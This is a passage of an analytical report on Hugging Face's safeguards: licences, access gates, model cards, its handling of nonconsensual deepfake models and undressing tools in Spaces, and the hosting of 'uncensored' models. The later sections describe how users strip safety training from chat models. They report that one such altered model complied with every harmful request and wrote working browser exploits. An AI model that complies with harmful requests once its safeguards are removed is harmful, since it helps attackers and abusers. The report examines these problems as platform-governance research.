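The Hub accepts any licence an uploader chooses, so its staff may have to interpret bans they would never have written. The word "political" is particularly difficult to apply, and a host that enforces these bans on request gives influence to whoever wrote them. Hugging Face could reduce this risk by enforcing only a published list of restrictions, such as the standard clauses that McDuff and colleagues propose, but developers with unusual concerns would then get less help from the site.

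### Access gates

Models on the Hub have no gate by default. To add one, the uploader turns on access requests in the model's settings and can add questions to the request form. Anyone who wants the files must then agree to share their username and email address with the uploader. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the standard setting is automatic approval, which grants access as soon as users share these details. Under manual approval, the uploader accepts or rejects each request. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains that rejected users cannot apply again and that uploaders can withdraw access at any time.

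Automatic approval gives the uploader a list of people who asked for the model but turns nobody away. Manual approval can let the uploader screen requests, much like the registration system for medical data that one critic had wanted for GPT-4chan. It can also support staged release, and Hugging Face describes early access to research models as a common use.

A gate can also strengthen a licence as a contract. Many licences are just files alongside the model, and downloaders may never read them. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website only links to, unless users had notice of them. The Hub lets uploaders require people to accept the licence explicitly before downloading, as the BigCode project did for its programming model StarCoder. Gorwa and Veale consider this kind of agreement stronger, though they note that it may face problems in some jurisdictions. Explicit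 acceptance would matter more if copyright turned out not to cover weights, because a contract can still bind the person who agreed to it, although someone who got the weights from a friend would not have accepted the licence this way.

The main weakness of access gates is that people can share ungated copies of a model. In February 2023 Solaiman, the essay's lead author, called gating "unreliable as a technical mechanism" for downloadable models, though she thought it still put up a barrier. In the forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, one user was still waiting for access to several of Meta's Llama models, and another recommended looking for an ungated copy. Such copies are easy to find for popular models, so gates mostly stop people who don't search for them.

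Access gates can also block people with good reasons to use a model. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a user called hallowheart reported being rejected for Meta's vision model SAM 3 and asked for another chance, describing non-commercial robotics research at the Harbin Institute of Technology. The post doesn't show why the request failed or whether the applicant's account was true. The decision depends on the uploader, who has to judge strangers from a short form. A large company can assign staff to this work, while a volunteer with a popular model may have little choice but to approve everyone.

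### Model cards

On the Hub, a model card is a text file that appears as the model's main page. The file begins with a block of structured data, such as the licence, the languages and the name of the parent model, which the site uses for search. Below it, Hugging Face's template has sections for intended uses, evaluation results, and bias, risks and limitations. Uploaders can leave any of these empty. In a Hugging Face study, respondents found the risks section the longest and hardest to complete.

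Most models on the Hugging Face Hub lack a complete model card. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025) narrowed the 700,072 models on the Hub in June 2024 to the 456,545 that were ready to use and had no gate. They scanned the cards with a Hugging Face tool and excluded filler such as "More information needed", which some software inserts automatically. Only 15.9 percent of the models had any documentation on performance, and 2.2 percent had any on risks and limitations.

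These numbers make the Hub look worse than it is for a typical user, since individuals had uploaded about 88 percent of the models and few of the models had many users. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also studied 7,092 models with public training data and known size. Their regression controlled for factors such as the developer's team size and the model's age and popularity. The odds that a card discussed risks were about 2.5 times as high if it also reported an evaluation.

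By contrast, among 789 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six tests, each standard-deviation increase in accuracy went with 53 percent lower odds of having risk documentation. The researchers suspect that competition for rank draws developers' attention away from safety. That is plausible, but fewer than 70 of the models had any risk documentation, and a correlation can't show what motivated the developers.

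Documentation also gets thinner as people adapt models. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30 percent of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Because fine-tuning can make a model less safe, a derived model may need its own risk assessment more than it needs a fuller copy of its parent's card.

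In the essay, however, Hugging Face promised to "robustly document" only the most-downloaded models. The study by Chae and colleagues is a better test of this promise. Of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026, 498 had a card and 376 had fields about safety. The contrast with the 2.2 percent is partly due to method, since Chakraborti and colleagues looked for a completed risks section. Even so, documentation is clearly more common among the most-downloaded models.

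Model cards often lack robust documentation. Chae and colleagues found many general warnings that a model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how the developer had tested it or when its safeguards failed. Only 183 of the 500 models had documentation with a keyword about harmful bias, one of the subjects Hugging Face named, and a keyword alone doesn't show that the developer examined the problem. Within this group, the more popular models did not have more thorough cards. Hugging Face has come close to getting a card onto every popular model, but what a card covers still depends much more on the developer than on the model's popularity. Cards from Meta and Google used many safety terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models used few.

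### Using the three together

Gorwa and Veale link Hugging Face's enthusiasm for OpenRAIL to *Stronger Together*, a 2023 paper by Pistilli and other company staff on how ethical charters, legal tools and technical documentation might support each other. Chae and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which the model card informs people, a use policy sets out what they may do, and the licence makes the policy binding.

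Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2 percent of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined. Neither the model cards nor the licences mention the policy, so many downloaders will never see it. Most of the Qwen models also carry the Apache 2.0 licence, whose broad permissions leave little room for extra restrictions. To address this, Chae and colleagues propose a licence designed for open weights that includes a standard use policy, and a safety card that reports the model's origins, safety training and adversarial test results. An access gate could then show people the terms before they download the files, but uploaders such as Alibaba would have to choose to use one.

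## Reporting and removal of harmful models, 2023 to 2026

Licences, gates and model cards depend on the uploader, but Hugging Face handles reports itself and can remove a model against the uploader's wishes. Reporting and removal are therefore the essay's main safeguards against people who upload harmful models on purpose.

### How a report works

Users can report a model, dataset or Space by opening a menu on its page, picking a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, something not working, or other) and writing a description. According to Hugging Face's help page *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion. Reports about comments go to the company's moderation team instead. The page doesn't mention the team reviewing reports about models, datasets or Spaces, though people can also email the company's safety address.

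Public reports suit disputes like the one over GPT-4chan, where other users could add evidence and everyone could see what the company decided. They are much less suitable for victims of sexual deepfakes, because a woman who publicly reports a model of herself also lets its maker know that she has found it.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes in *Hugging Face* that the security firm Protect AI scans models on the Hub for malicious code, and that users can see the results before downloading. These automatic scans protect the person who downloads a model. For models that harm other people, Hugging Face seems to depend much more on reports.

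### The content policy

The essay listed an artifact's origin, handling and use as considerations, not yet as rules. In June 2023 the company updated its content policy. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent a core value, both in what users see and in how people's identities are represented. It kept the essay's preference for persuasion. Staff would help users and repository owners settle conflicts, "intervening only when necessary".

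The current version dates from April 2025. Its bans include:

- sexual content used for harassment or bullying, or created without explicit consent
- any sexual content involving minors
- unlawful, defamatory, fraudulent or intentionally deceptive content
- content designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code

The policy makes such content "subject to immediate action", as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Hugging Face can remove it and suspend or close the uploader's account. Uploaders who disagree can complain to the company or go to a certified out-of-court settlement body. Staff may also act against other kinds of content, again guided by consent.

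These bans are easier to apply than the essay's three considerations because staff can ask what someone designed a model to do and whether the people it depicts agreed. But a model can cause harm its maker didn't design it to cause, and the makers of general-purpose tools never know whose photo a user will supply.

One clause requires users, before publication, to take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that an upload could help generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas labels it a rule for Australian users, so it may not apply elsewhere. It also relies on uploaders to take those steps, and the ones most likely to cause harm are the least likely to comply.

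Hugging Face staff applied the principle of consent unevenly early on. When the company removed singing AI models of Xi Jinping, a co-founder cited the software's licence but added that impersonation without consent broke the site's own terms. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that similar models of President Joe Biden were still available.

### Models of real people, 2025

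The policy faced a much larger test from users of Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models that people used mainly for pornography. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models of real people, and its users began copying the models to the Hub. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported more than 5,000 of them there.

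The users organised the copying on the chat service Discord and shared software for uploading models in batches. They gave the copies names such as "Test model" so that people searching the Hub for a celebrity would not find them, and kept an index on a separate website. 404 Media traced the copies through that index, using a list of Civitai's deleted models compiled by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich.

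The count covers models that can depict real people, whether or not anyone used them for sexual images. Two were of Vladimir Putin, which people might want for satire. 404 Media acknowledged that the policy doesn't explicitly forbid a model of a real person, which produces sexual images only if someone asks for them. But most of the models were of female celebrities, and 404 Media had previously shown that people used such models to make pornography without consent.

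404 Media contrasted Hugging Face's hosting of these models with the essay's "consentful" tag. The tag only marks good projects, so hosting the models didn't break any promise attached to it. The criticism is still fair, because Hugging Face had also made consent a core value of its policy but had no specific rule for models of people who never agreed to them.

Hugging Face could have detected the models despite their disguised names by comparing uploads with the Zurich list. Civitai had identified each file by its hash, a number computed from the file's contents that is the same for every exact copy. Uploaders could have avoided a match by altering each file slightly, but that would have made bulk copying more work.

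Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, argue that obstacles to misuse reduce harm even when they can't prevent it. They compare two image generators from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 closed and filtered both prompts and images, and the researchers know of no successful large-scale use of it for sexual deepfakes of particular people. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion's weights with a filter that users could easily disable, and a surge in such images followed. The comparison favours closed release, but the researchers conclude that hosting platforms can also reduce harm. In their view, a platform that doesn't look for models designed for this abuse foreseeably makes it worse.

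About a week after 404 Media's report, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described models that clearly broke the existing rules. Dozens had file names showing they were for making pornographic images of female celebrities. One, online for almost five months, was for making sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance. Many were small add-ons that adapt a general image model to one person.

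Transformer sent Hugging Face the links, and by 24 July the company had removed only some of the models. It had not banned the few users who had uploaded much of the material. Brigitte Tousignant, its head of communications, said the team was always working to identify content that broke the guidelines and asked people to report it. She did not answer when Transformer asked whether the company was searching for such models itself.

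Staff would not have needed to make a difficult judgement about context, because the file names were explicit, the policy already banned the content, and one prolific uploader mentioned the Civitai archive in a public profile. Hugging Face left most of the searching to outsiders and did not complete the removals even after receiving links.

### Undressing tools in Spaces, 2026

These models were files that users downloaded. In July 2026 AI Forensics, a European non-profit, reported on Hugging Face Spaces, where anyone can upload a photo and edit it in the browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes three tests.

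They first looked for filters. On 25 June they collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each, and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Of nearly 500 Spaces, 3 percent showed signs of checking their output, and none checked the prompts or photos that users sent. The language model may have misread some of the code, and the review would have missed filters outside a Space's own code, such as those run by an outside service that generates the images.

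Bouchaud and Semenzin tested what the tools actually produced. They took the models behind the nine highest-ranked image-editing Spaces, gave each an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and asked for a topless version. They used one simple prompt and didn't try to get around any safeguards. Seven of the nine models produced one. Nine tools are too few to estimate a rate for the whole Hub, and as TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) points out, the result doesn't show that every model there is unsafe. But because these Spaces ranked highest, a visitor looking for an image editor could easily have found one that did this.

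To see what people wanted from such tools, the researchers also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 requests in 33 languages. A language model classified the requests, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The model classed 73 percent as sexual. Of these, 83 percent were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photo, and 95 percent of those people were women. The researchers judged that 6.7 percent of the sexual requests, or about 50, targeted a minor. Most of the targets were not celebrities, since 3.6 percent of all requests involved recognisable people.

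The 73 percent could be too high, because every request failed and someone who tried again in different words would count twice. Bouchaud and Semenzin call it a lower bound because they had not advertised the Spaces for sexual use, but that doesn't rule out overcounting. To protect privacy, they recorded no accounts or addresses, so they couldn't tell how many people made the requests. They also couldn't tell how many photos showed real people. The test is better evidence that the demand exists than of its share of all image editing on the Hub, but several hundred such requests in a week to a few unadvertised Spaces is a lot.

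The findings are a stronger criticism of Hugging Face's moderation than of open weights. Nobody can enforce a filter on a downloaded image model, but a Space runs the model on a server, where visitors can't remove a filter and the company can switch the app off. Hugging Face could therefore keep the weights available and still stop offering free undressing tools to people with no technical skill. Open weights do play a part, since they let developers build these Spaces without anyone's permission, but the company has much the same control over a Space as a closed developer has over its service.

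### Whether Hugging Face could filter Spaces

WIRED, which covered the findings, first reported that Hugging Face had not answered its questions, though some pages promoting undressing services disappeared after WIRED contacted the company. Hugging Face later acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools used safeguards and said it was working on the problem, but argued that the technology did not allow it to check every request and result on the site. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, however, had told WIRED that the company could easily filter a system's inputs and outputs.

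The company's reply is more plausible for the whole platform than for the Spaces at issue. Developers write their own code for Spaces, and many of the apps don't involve images, so a single filter for all of them would be hard to build. But Hugging Face could require a filter on image editors alone. Most of the few Spaces that checked their output used Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, which checks for explicit content before the user sees the image. That filter is already available, though it would miss some explicit images and block some harmless ones.

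The company could also test the apps instead of reading users' prompts. On 5 August, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) added that the group had built a prototype that tests whether an app can produce these images, and had used it to find such Spaces automatically. This doesn't prove that Hugging Face could scan every prompt, but it makes the claim that it can't a weaker excuse for inaction. A Space that can produce these images may still be an ordinary photo editor with many innocent users, so the sensible response would usually be to make its developer add a filter, and to remove the app only if the developer refuses.

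### Official responses

Two days after the findings came out, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, the ranking member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Delangue (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She asked how Hugging Face reviewed Spaces before they became public, how many tools it had found that could make these images, and how many it had removed. She also asked whether it had ever tried to filter prompts or outputs, what had prevented it, and how victims could report a tool. She set a deadline of 20 August. Figures on detection and removal would be especially useful because journalists' examples can't show how many harmful models the company catches on its own.

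*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported that Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, had referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police platform for reporting illegal online content.

New European law may have more effect. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to create sexual images of people without their consent, or that lack reasonable safeguards against creating them. The ban was due to take effect on 2 December, once the Council of the EU had formally adopted it. The safeguards rule matters most for Spaces, because most of the tools that AI Forensics tested were described as general image editors. It is less clear who would have to comply because, as TechRepublic notes, the platform, the model's publisher, the app's developer and the company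 that runs the model may all be different parties.

### Models without their safety training

Some users alter chat models so that they no longer refuse harmful requests, then share them on the Hub. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in November that in July the Hub had hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", about 0.2 percent of the 2.9 million models on the site at the time. The count relies on uploaders' labels, so it misses untagged altered models, and it doesn't measure how many people used any of the models for harm.

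Hugging Face's policy bans models designed for hacking, but a model that no longer refuses requests isn't necessarily designed for a particular use. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safety training, told Stokel-Walker that the process simply "turns a model into an answering machine". Ordinary models may also refuse legitimate requests from security testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems.

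In early October, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai. The altered version's name advertised it for offensive cyber use. Other models by the same uploader stayed up, including another altered GLM-5.3 that users could access just by accepting conditions. Models that other people advertised for attacks also stayed up. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

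If the name was the reason, an uploader can easily avoid the rule by giving the same file a neutral name, as the Civitai archivists did. A test of the model's abilities would be harder to evade, but Hugging Face would then have to decide how much hacking ability is too much, and many ordinary coding models would come close to the limit.

Better models have made this decision more important. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. In a separate test, Anthropic found that the model complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM, and people who update their browsers may already be protected against known flaws. Still, the findings make it harder to rely on the low risk that Kapoor and colleagues assigned to automated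 hacking in early 2024.

Removing a model can achieve less than removing a Space, because downloaded copies survive and determined criminals can strip the safeguards themselves. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that criminals can do this but told Stokel-Walker that there is a gap between doing it yourself and having the finished models available to everyone. As with GPT-4chan, removing the ready-made version would at least make misuse less convenient.

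### Nvidia's planned purchase

Stokel-Walker wrote that Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face had made its handling of uncensored models more of an issue, though Nvidia had so far only agreed to buy the company. Huang (2026) announced the $12.93 billion agreement on 3 September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. The deal still needed regulatory approval. It was expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) and secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator.

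Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the Hub would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's hardware. He listed safety among the things Nvidia could help improve but made no specific commitment on moderation. Nvidia could pay for more moderation, but it also sells the chips many people use to run open models, so it has a commercial reason to want models shared widely.

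That interest could also favour better moderation. The summary of the filing mentions a new warning to investors that governments might restrict open models, which would affect the platform. If Hugging Face keeps failing to deal with sexual deepfakes it could stop, it gives governments a reason to impose such restrictions.
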